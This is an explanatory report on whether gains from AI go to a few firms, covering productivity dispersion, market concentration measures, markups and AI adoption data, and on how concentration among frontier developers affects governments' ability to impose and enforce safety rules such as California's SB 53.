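# Concentrated gains from AI and the power of governments to set safety rules

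## What do "frontier firm", "concentration" and "leverage" mean here?

Gains from artificial intelligence (AI) are concentrated when a small number of firms capture most of the extra output, profit or market position that AI makes possible. Economists care about this because a small group of highly productive firms pulled away from the rest over the past few decades, and AI may continue that pattern or reverse it. People who work on AI safety care because a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a government that wants those models to be safe has to change what those companies do.

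The question has an economic part, who gains from AI, and a political part, whether concentration makes it easier or harder for governments to impose safety requirements, check what developers do and get them to act together. Most of the evidence on gains concerns firms that use AI, but most safety rules apply to firms that make it. For example, rules about training advanced models will not apply to an insurer that halves its claims costs with a model bought from a developer, even though it may leave other insurers far behind.

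### Two kinds of frontier firm

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "frontier firm", which economists use for one of the most productive firms in an industry. In *The best versus the rest*, a chapter published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal use the common cut-off of the top 5 per cent of firms by productivity, within each broad industry and year, across 24 countries. They call the other firms laggards. A plainer name for a firm in the top group is a productivity leader.

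By this definition, every industry has leaders, even industries that no new technology has reached, and the list can change every year. There can also be many leaders, such as 200 in an industry with 4,000 firms.

In AI policy, a frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It can be wasteful and lose money, just as a productivity leader can be a cement maker with no AI. Some companies are plausibly both frontier developers and productivity leaders. Google, for example, trains frontier models, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) mentions a directive at the company to build generative AI into every product with more than a billion users.

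Lawmakers need a more precise test than "at or near the highest level", and they mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer above that threshold is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the European threshold but not California's.

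A legal test of this kind is called a capability threshold, although compute and revenue are only stand-ins for what a model can do. Developers use the same term for the levels of dangerous ability at which their own safety policies require more precautions. A fixed number becomes outdated as the best models improve, which is presumably why SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

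### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration can take three forms, any of which can happen without the others. Gains can go to the productivity leaders in each industry, whatever the source of their lead. They can go to the firms that use AI best, which may be existing leaders, newcomers or former laggards. And a few companies can dominate the building of frontier models.

Suppose three companies build all the advanced models and sell access cheaply to everyone. If the models help weak firms more than strong ones, the gap between firms shrinks while model-building stays concentrated. Now suppose dozens of companies offer equally good models, but only firms with clean data and capable managers benefit much from them. Most of the gains then go to those firms, even though many companies build models.

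*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that competition and limits on pricing may leave most of AI's economic value with end users rather than developers. If so, a developer could be small in the national accounts and still have a model that worries a safety regulator.

### Measuring the gap between firms

Productivity is output divided by input, and a lot depends on which input. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It is simple to calculate, but it makes a firm with a great deal of machinery look more efficient than it is. Total factor productivity, or TFP, corrects for this by comparing output with all the measured inputs together. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, writes it as the term A in

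Y = A × F(K, L, M),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. Under a common assumption about the function F, this becomes TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c), where each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input.

Suppose two furniture workshops have ten workers each. The first has 40 machines and makes 200 chairs a day, while the second has 10 machines and makes 100. Labour productivity is 20 chairs per worker in the first and 10 in the second. If we leave materials aside and set both remaining exponents at one half, the combined input is √(40 × 10) = 20 for the first workshop and √(10 × 10) = 10 for the second. Dividing output by combined input gives a TFP of 10 for both, so the first workshop's lead in labour productivity comes entirely from its extra machines.

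TFP also has weaknesses. It is a residual, the part of output that measured inputs fail to explain, so better-trained staff or well-organised data can show up as productivity if nobody has counted them as inputs. Researchers usually see a firm's revenue rather than the quantity it produces. Syverson points out that a firm able to charge more because it has few rivals will then look more productive than it is. This matters for any argument about concentration, because high measured TFP can come from efficiency or market power.

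The productivity gap within an industry is usually summarized by the 90/10 ratio, which is the productivity of the plant at the 90th percentile divided by that of the plant at the 10th. In narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, Syverson found an average gap of 0.651 in logarithms, which is a ratio of 1.92 (e^0.651). Syverson (2012) gives saw-blade making as an example of such an industry. Even within industries this narrow, the plant near the top typically gets almost twice as much output as the plant near the bottom from the same measured inputs. The survey also cites estimates for China and India with average ratios above five.

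A producer typically keeps between 60 and 80 per cent of its TFP advantage from one year to the next, so a plant 10 per cent above the norm would be roughly 6 to 8 per cent above it a year later.

Economists call differences in productivity between firms productivity dispersion. It can grow because the leaders speed up or because the rest stall, and the size of the gap alone does not show which happened. Stalling suggests a problem with diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice from the firms that have it first to everyone else. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal suspect that slower diffusion caused much of the divergence they found.

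### Measuring concentration in a market

Market concentration describes how much of a market firms hold, while dispersion compares how well they produce. Concentration is calculated from market shares, each firm's percentage of total sales. One measure adds the shares of the largest three or four firms. The standard alternative, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), adds the squares of every firm's share.

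The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. If four sellers of AI models have shares of 30, 30, 25 and 15 per cent, the index is 900 + 900 + 625 + 225 = 2,650. With ten sellers of equal size, it is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, and the index runs from close to zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI supply chains. The four-seller market is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms.

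The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) treats a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since confirmed. The guidelines also consider how much a merger raises the index. The rise is always twice the product of the merging firms' percentage shares, and in a highly concentrated market a rise of more than 100 points is enough for the agencies to presume that the merger will enhance market power. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, two of ten equal firms merge and the index rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If the two smallest sellers in the four-firm market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 15 = 750, to 3,400.

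A high index does not prove market power, though. Akimitsu notes that efficient firms may simply have won customers, and that measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. In one study Akimitsu reviews, concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

The index is also limited as a guide to safety because it measures sales. If a fifth developer entered the imaginary market and took 1 per cent of total sales from the smallest firm, the index would drop from 2,650 to 2,622, a change an antitrust lawyer would ignore. But a safety regulator would have five companies to watch instead of four, and the newcomer's model could be as dangerous as any other.

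### What a government needs in order to have leverage

Governance leverage is a government's ability to change what developers do about safety, whether by rules, inspection, penalties or brokered agreement. It helps to split this into four abilities, because a government can have some without the others.

**Imposing a requirement** takes legal authority and a definition of who must obey. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

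**Seeing whether developers meet the rules.** Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All of this information comes from the companies, so a government could check compliance better with an inspector or outside auditor who can look without asking them.

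SB 53 creates civil penalties for breaches, and their size affects whether they deter developers. A developer that cares only about money will comply when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what it saves by cheating. If cheating saves $50 million and the regulator catches one breach in five, the penalty has to be above $250 million to deter it.

**Getting rivals to act together.** Each developer may be willing to spend more time on safety if its competitors do the same. Without that assurance, it faces race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. A government can provide that assurance by passing a rule that binds them all or by brokering an agreement.

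The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a brokered agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) gives its official name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies that signed alongside President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord brings rivals together, but the steps are voluntary and carry no legal penalty. According to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

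Companies that make agreements with their rivals risk scrutiny under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that this risk may deter developers from working together on safety at all.

Two things can weaken all four abilities. One is the state's dependence on the firm. Akimitsu traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large country can turn a smaller trading partner's dependence into political power. A supplier can gain power over a government in the same way. Vipra and Korinek observe that a model provider can cut off its customers unilaterally, which would be catastrophic for businesses built on the model. If ministries and hospitals run on one developer's model, an order to suspend that model hurts the state that issues it. Dependence can also be less direct. Rugaber and colleagues report that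 investment in data centres has accelerated the American economy and boosted the stock market. Few governments would lightly put those gains at risk.

The other is that some suppliers fall outside the rule. They may be in another country or below the capability threshold, or they may have released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and no later order can recall. The California legislature acknowledged part of this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

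### Fewer targets, stronger targets

The optimistic argument about concentration is that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. A regulator with 20 inspectors can assign five to each of four developers, but only one to every two developers if there are forty. Closer inspection raises the chance of catching a breach, and in the example above a regulator that caught half of all breaches instead of a fifth would need a penalty of only $100 million. It is also easier to bring four chief executives together for talks than forty. Vipra and Korinek report that AI safety researchers have made the monitoring argument, and add that fierce competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research. According to Brookings's summary of *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, producers under less pressure from rivals may take more account of the safety risks they create.

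The pessimistic argument is that regulators have fewer firms to target, but those firms are more powerful. A developer with ten times the revenue may save ten times as much by ignoring a rule, which again raises the penalty needed to deter it. It can hire better lawyers and more lobbyists. It may also be the only supplier of something the state needs, so officials hesitate to use a penalty the law allows. Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration raises the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry steers its own regulation to its advantage, and so reduces governments' ability to enforce safety rules. They also think a few firms earning monopoly profits might develop powerful models faster than many smaller ones could, leaving regulators less time.

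Both arguments can be right about their own mechanism, so the disagreement is about how much easier it is for a regulator to monitor a few firms, how much less willing it is to act against them, and how much dangerous capability lies with suppliers it cannot reach. Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new entrants while holding existing firms to high safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities. These two goals are in some tension, because each entrant that succeeds in building a frontier model is one more developer for the regulator to monitor.

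## Did recent productivity gains go to a few firms?

From about 2000 until the pandemic, output per worker rose quickly in rich countries' most productive firms and hardly at all in their other firms. Nearly all the evidence about these leading firms predates generative AI. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is real, whether the leaders sped up or the other firms stalled, and what caused it. The last question matters most for AI, because only some of the proposed causes would apply to it.

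### What the OECD studies found

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal first reported the pattern in 2015, in *Frontier firms, technology diffusion and public policy*, a study of 23 countries. The leading firms were typically larger, younger and more profitable than other firms, and more likely to patent or to belong to a multinational group. The OECD's *The future of productivity* (2015) defined leaders as the 100 most productive firms in each broad industry. It found that leaders' output per worker in manufacturing grew by 3.5 per cent a year over the 2000s, compared with 0.5 per cent for other firms.

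A year later, in *The best versus the rest*, the three economists switched to the top 5 per cent. They used Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, and kept only firms averaging more than 20 employees because Orbis covers small firms poorly. Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity in manufacturing grew by 2.8 per cent a year at the leading firms and 0.6 per cent at the rest. In services excluding finance, the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 per cent.

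These rates compare the leading firms of 2001 with those of 2013, which may be different companies. Orbis covers more firms every year, many of them small, so defining the leaders as the top 5 per cent would have let weaker firms into the group and understated its growth. Andrews and his co-authors therefore fixed the number of leaders in each industry, at about 80 in a typical one, and let the membership change. The result held when they used the top 100 firms or the top 10 per cent, and when they left out multinationals, which can shift profits between countries.

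About three-quarters of the 2013 productivity gap between leading and lagging firms already existed in 2007, long before any company could buy access to a large language model. From 2001 to 2007 the leaders' productivity grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year and the laggards' by about 1 per cent. After 2008 the leaders' growth slowed to about 1 per cent a year and the laggards' productivity stopped growing.

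Growth in capital per worker explains little of the widening productivity gap between leading and lagging firms. In manufacturing, laggards added capital per worker slightly faster than leaders did, so the gap widened entirely because of total factor productivity (TFP). In services, both capital per worker and TFP contributed.

*The best versus the rest* also directly tests whether weak firms were still catching up. In standard growth theory, a firm far behind the leaders should grow faster because it has more to copy. Andrews and his co-authors regressed each firm's TFP growth on its distance from the leaders in the previous year, allowing for its size, age, industry and country. Firms further behind did grow faster, but the boost from a given distance shrank by almost 30 per cent between the late 1990s and the end of the period.

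The top group also became harder to enter. In services, 33 per cent of the leaders in 2001–2003 had been leaders two years earlier, compared with 43 per cent in 2011–2013. Meanwhile the share of young firms fell, and old firms that kept losing money became more likely to survive.

### Did the top pull away or the bottom fall behind?

Another OECD study, *The Great Divergence(s)* (Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo, 2017), used firm data from 16 countries and instead found that productivity gaps widened mainly at the bottom, as the least productive firms fell further behind the middle. The most productive firms pulled away from the middle only in services, and only after 2005.

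Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Andrews and his co-authors pooled all their countries, so a laggard in one country could be compared with a leader in another, and they left out most small firms. A study of dispersion within countries that includes small firms will find that more of it comes from the least productive firms. Both results could hold if a few global firms did very well and many small domestic ones did badly.

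The OECD's *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (2024) describes work by Criscuolo and colleagues that separated the most productive firms moving ahead from the least productive falling further behind. When the most productive firms moved ahead of the rest, aggregate productivity tended to grow faster in the following years, which is consistent with successful innovation by those firms. Aggregate growth tended to be lower when the least productive firms fell further behind, which is consistent with slow diffusion.

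### Superstar firms

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen (2020) asked why the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, had been falling in the United States. They proposed that sales were moving towards very productive firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales.

Suppose ordinary firms in an industry pay out 70 per cent of their value added in wages, and a superstar firm pays out 40 per cent. If the superstar produces a fifth of the industry's value added, labour's share is 64 per cent. If it grows to two-fifths, labour's share drops to 58 per cent, even though no firm has changed the share it pays in wages.

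One study of US census data from 1982 to 2012 found that the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 38 to 43 per cent in the average manufacturing industry and roughly doubled in retail. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the industries where sales became most concentrated had the largest falls in labour's share and the fastest productivity growth. A 2024 OECD paper reports a similar shift of value added towards firms with high productivity and persistently low labour shares.

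In this fairly benign account of concentration, customers choose the better firm, that firm grows, and productivity rises. The outcome is less benign if the firm then uses its position to raise prices or keep rivals out.

### Markups and how to measure them

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, argued that prices did rise. They estimated markups, the percentage by which a firm's price exceeds its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), for publicly traded American firms. The average markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016, but the median firm's markup barely changed. Nearly all the increase came from firms that already had high markups and from the growth of those firms.

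Nobody can look up a firm's marginal cost in its accounts, so economists infer it. The usual formula is

μ = θ / s,

where μ is the markup, θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of some input it can adjust freely, and s is that input's cost as a share of revenue. A firm without market power keeps buying the input until θ and s are equal, which gives a markup of 1. A firm with market power stops sooner, to keep its output scarce and its price high. If θ is 0.7 and the input takes 50 per cent of revenue, the markup is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, or 40 per cent above marginal cost.

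Critics disputed both parts of the formula. James Traina pointed out in 2018 that companies have moved spending from production towards marketing and management, which accountants record separately. If a researcher counts only production costs, s falls and the markup appears to rise even when prices and total costs have not changed. When Traina included marketing and management costs, he found a much smaller increase in markups.

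In *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch (2021) identified a problem with θ, which researchers usually have to estimate from revenue. In the example above, 1 per cent more input gives 0.7 per cent more output, but the firm has to lower its price to sell the extra output, so revenue rises by only 0.5 per cent. A researcher who mistakes the revenue figure for the output figure calculates 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and concludes that the firm has no market power. Calculated from revenue, the ratio is 1 however much market power the firm has, so it cannot measure market power.

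These objections also affect the OECD findings. *The best versus the rest* used a formula of this kind to check whether the leading firms were better at producing or just charged more. It found that markups explained none of the divergence in manufacturing and less than a third of it in services. But it had data on revenue, not quantities, and it acknowledged that the method could show how markups changed and how they differed between groups, but not their true level. The check makes it less likely that prices explain the whole gap, but it does not establish how much of the gap they explain.

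### Objections to the superstar story

Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, questioned whether national concentration is a useful guide to competition, since concentration in local markets fell while the national figure rose. Both can happen when a chain expands. Suppose four towns have two shops each, all of equal size. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is 5,000 in each town and 1,250 nationally. If a chain then opens in every town and takes a third of sales, drawn equally from the two existing shops, the index falls to 3,333 in each town and rises to 1,667 nationally.

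For retail, the best data contradict the finding. *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2022) uses census records of every American shop's sales by product from 1992 to 2012. Local concentration rose almost in parallel with national concentration in most markets and for most products. These records are more detailed than most earlier data, so they deserve more weight for retail, but they do not cover other industries.

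Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *Fading Stars*, found that the largest American firms were no larger relative to the economy, and no more productive, than the top firms of earlier decades. They also found that the largest firms' contribution to national productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since about 2000. These findings do not directly contradict Autor and colleagues, because the four biggest firms in an industry can gain sales from smaller rivals while adding less to growth than their predecessors did.

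*Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) found that the productivity gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of firms in its sample shrank by 12 per cent from 2003 to 2015. Productivity rose by 15 per cent at the 10th percentile but by only 2.5 per cent at the 90th. Studies usually find that the gap has widened, but not always, and a narrowing gap can be bad news when it results from stalled growth among the most productive firms.

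### Four explanations

Economists have offered four main explanations for the divergence, and they overlap.

In a winner-take-most market, the best product gets nearly all the sales, even if the next best is almost as good. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the best supplier can serve everyone, and some products become more useful as more people use them. *The best versus the rest* found that the divergence was sharpest in services that rely heavily on information technology, such as programming and data storage. Sales of the top 2 per cent of firms in these services grew by 14 per cent on average over the period, compared with 7 per cent for the top 2 per cent in other services.

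James Bessen puts more weight on software that large firms build for themselves and do not sell, such as a retailer's system for managing stock. This software is an intangible asset, like brands, staff training and ways of organising work. It costs a lot to build and little to extend. If the cost is spread over one year's sales, a $1 billion system adds $1 to each sale for a chain with a billion sales a year and $100 for a rival with ten million. The OECD lists several studies that link proprietary software to rising concentration and to leading firms being displaced less often.

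Philippon and others blame weaker competition, especially weaker enforcement of competition law. Some OECD evidence also links divergence to weak competition, although it concerns regulation that protects existing firms. Divergence was much greater in industries where governments had done least to open markets. Andrews and his co-authors estimated that if retail and professional services had been opened to competition as fast as telecommunications, the gap might have grown up to 50 per cent less. The estimate is a projection from a correlation, and governments may have reformed the industries that were changing anyway.

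Akcigit and Ates argue that knowledge now passes more slowly from leading firms to laggards. As the OECD describes their account, leaders may have learned to protect what they know, for example by buying up patents defensively. Laggards then see little chance of catching up and invest less in trying, which puts less pressure on leaders to innovate. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) describes a related model by Olmstead-Rumsey, in which the laggards' innovations get worse. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found some direct evidence of discouragement in 2009. When foreign firms entered a market, local firms near the technological frontier innovated more and those far behind gave up.

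Diffusion can also slow without anyone obstructing it, because new technologies may demand skills and organisation that weak firms lack. In *Last but Not Least* (2024), Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues studied 13 countries from 1995 to 2014 and found that laggard firms caught up more slowly in industries that use a lot of digital technology or skilled labour, especially in countries where many workers had the wrong skills for their jobs.

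### Is the gap still widening?

In 2024 the OECD updated the comparison between the global top 5 per cent of firms and the rest, and found that the productivity gap kept growing until the pandemic. *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*, a chapter of the OECD's 2026 productivity compendium, covers the years to 2024 but compares firms by size. On average across 33 countries, firms with fewer than 250 workers were 70.5 per cent as productive as larger ones in 2013 and about 65 per cent as productive in 2024. The gap widened in 20 of the 32 countries with data for both years.

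That figure needs care because it uses sales per worker, without adjusting for inflation, and multinationals distort it in places like Ireland. Firm size is also a poor guide to productivity, since about 95 per cent of the variation in productivity within an industry is between firms of similar size. In information and communication, where one would most expect superstars, the productivity of smaller firms rose from 53 to 64 per cent of that of large ones.

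*Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), a series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, compares the productivity of American factories at the 75th and 25th percentiles of their industry. The table gives the ratio between the two in the average manufacturing industry, converted from logarithms.

| | 1987 | 2000 | 2008 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, all plants equal | 2.34 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
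| Output per hour, larger plants count for more | 2.13 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| TFP, all plants equal | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| TFP, larger plants count for more | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

All four gaps were wider in 2021 than in 1987. But the TFP gap has not grown since 2008, which suggests that much of the later widening of the gap in output per hour came from differences in equipment and materials. The Bureau warns against reading much into short-term movements, because plants rotate in and out of its sample. Comparing the 75th and 25th percentiles also ignores the top quarter of plants, so it would miss a few plants becoming far more productive than the rest.

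The official American figures on retail productivity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025), cover every fifth year from 1987 and stop in 2017. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2025), which developed those data, found that the weakest shops fell further behind the middle. When shops were weighted by the number of people they employ, however, dispersion in the middle of the range decreased, because a growing share of retail work is in chain stores that perform much alike. Retail became more concentrated in a few chains, while the shops where most people work became more similar.

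On balance, the productivity gap between leading and lagging firms was still widening in most countries at the end of the data, though more slowly than before 2008. None of the series can yet show how generative AI has affected it.

### What caused it, and what could carry over to AI

The evidence on what widened the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest is mostly circumstantial. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal wrote in *The best versus the rest* that their data could not separate winner-take-most effects from slower diffusion. They did find that overall productivity was weaker in industries where the gap grew more. A rise in the gap of about 35 per cent, roughly what happened between 2001 and 2007, was associated with total factor productivity 3.5 per cent lower. This counts against the leaders' success being the whole explanation, because those industries should then have done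 better than others.

Autor and colleagues, by contrast, found that productivity grew faster in the industries that concentrated most. The two results come from different countries and periods and use different measures. Sales can shift to more productive firms, which raises an industry's average productivity, while the firms left behind stop learning, which lowers it. Most plausibly, digital technology and intangible assets gave some firms a real advantage, and poor diffusion and weak competition in some industries made that advantage last. How much each contributed is still unknown.

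The diffusion mechanism is the most likely to carry over to firms that use AI. To get much out of a model, a company has to reorganise work, train people and put its data in order, and well-run firms find this easier. More productive firms were more likely to adopt AI even before the generative boom, according to the OECD. *Rewiring Europe* (2026) attributes Europe's weak productivity mainly to the poor transmission of innovation to the wider economy, including firms' limited ability to absorb new technologies, and a better model does not fix that. But Andrews and his co-authors also raised the possibility that early adopters are simply the first to learn, in which case a gap would open and later close.

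Bessen's mechanism applies less well to firms that use AI. A small retailer could not buy a giant competitor's inventory system, but it can rent the same AI model as the giant. Any advantage would then have to come from what a firm adds to the model, such as its own data or custom software.

Winner-take-most effects seem more relevant to frontier developers, who spend enormous sums to train a model and can then sell it worldwide. The dispute about local markets matters little there, since customers in every town can buy from the same developers. The cost of the computing needed to run a model for each customer would limit the effect, while sellers of ordinary software largely avoid that cost.

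Measurement problems will also affect estimates of the gains from AI. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) explains that company accounts and national statistics record spending on training and reorganisation poorly, and AI requires both. Firms that invest heavily can look unproductive at first and unusually productive later. An international accounting standard agreed in 2025 will capture more of the spending on data, software and AI, but the OECD does not expect enough countries to have figures for comparison before the early 2030s.

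## Will AI widen the gap between the firms that use it?

AI will probably widen the gap between the firms that use it, at least for some years, although nobody has yet measured this happening. Larger and more productive firms have adopted AI sooner than others. Experiments on individual workers suggest the opposite, because the weakest workers often gain most from an AI assistant. This section covers firms that use AI, from banks to corner shops, and discusses frontier developers only as sellers and sources of data.

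### Larger firms adopt sooner

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The share jumped to about 18 per cent, but figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

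Large firms are well ahead in using AI. US Census Bureau figures published in October 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, put use at 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent of firms with 20 to 49. Use has risen in every size group since February, but large firms moved first. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, the Bureau found no significant change between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees. The pattern is similar in Britain, where *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at 24.3 per cent of firms with fewer than ten staff and 44.4 per cent of those with 250 or more.

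Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 per cent of American firms but account for 56.2 per cent of employment, according to a Federal Reserve note reported by TechInformed. Measures of AI adoption therefore depend on how firms are counted. Using Census data for last winter, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

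Firm size is a poor guide to productivity, however, so these figures do not show that the most productive firms are ahead. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms use AI, with use more common at more productive firms. Use is also more common at younger firms, so AI is not simply strengthening old incumbents. This adoption rate is far above the Census figure, probably in part because most firms in the Census survey are tiny.

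Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's paid workplace product, to the finances of American public companies. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for the median company without an account. Size predicted adoption better than revenue per employee did. A company with 2.7 times as many employees was 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year, while one with 2.7 times the revenue per employee was only 0.4 to 0.9 points more likely.

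That study has two weaknesses. Companies without an account may use a rival's product, and the research comes from the seller. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two, both academics, were its paid contractors.

### The heaviest users

AI use has become much more uneven among firms that already pay for it. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In June 2026 the top tenth of customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as customers in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3.

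OpenAI calls the top tenth "frontier firms", which gives the phrase a third meaning. These firms are heavy users of OpenAI's products, but not necessarily productivity leaders or AI developers.

The ratio measures use, and it can rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with productivity. AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves, generate far more text than a chat assistant, and OpenAI's agent Codex accounted for 64 per cent of enterprise customers' tokens in June. Suppose a firm has 100 users who each generate 10,000 tokens a week by chatting. If ten of them switch to agents and generate a million tokens a week each, the firm's average rises almost elevenfold, to 109,000, though the other 90 have changed nothing.

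OpenAI also re-ranks its customers every month, so the top tenth in June may include many firms that were not there in January. And OpenAI benefits if its customers worry about falling behind, though it does describe tokens as an imperfect measure of business value. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, made the same point in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026), and said that measuring the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult to do". He also compared the gap to those in earlier waves of technology such as the internet, when early adopters pulled ahead and the rest caught up once the gains were proven.

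Only weak evidence suggests that the most productive firms use AI most heavily. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies using ChatGPT most intensively tended to have higher revenue per employee. Once they controlled for other characteristics, the link was no longer statistically significant, and larger companies used ChatGPT less per employee than smaller ones. As Forlini notes, the revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so the data cannot show whether heavy use raised revenue.

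### What firms say they have gained

The gains that executives report are small, and most firms have none. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. When they asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker that year, the average answer was 1.8 per cent. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated

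implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

A firm that credits AI with 1 per cent more revenue and half a per cent fewer staff has an implied gain of 1.5 per cent. On this measure the average gain was only 0.6 per cent.

Few firms accounted for that average. The 75th percentile of the implied gain was zero, so at most a quarter of firms had any gain, while the firm at the 90th percentile gained 3 per cent. For 2026 the executives expected an average implied gain of 1.8 per cent and a gain of 3 per cent at the 75th percentile. If they are right, the gains will grow and reach more firms.

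The gains also differed by industry, from about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to 0.8 per cent in finance. That difference is much smaller than the lead of about 2 percentage points in annual growth that top manufacturers had over the rest before generative AI.

Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller effects. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, although on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

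All these figures are executives' own estimates, and people can be badly wrong about how AI affects their work. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research by the economist aleximas, describes a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The sample was small and the tools are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason not to rely on self-reports.

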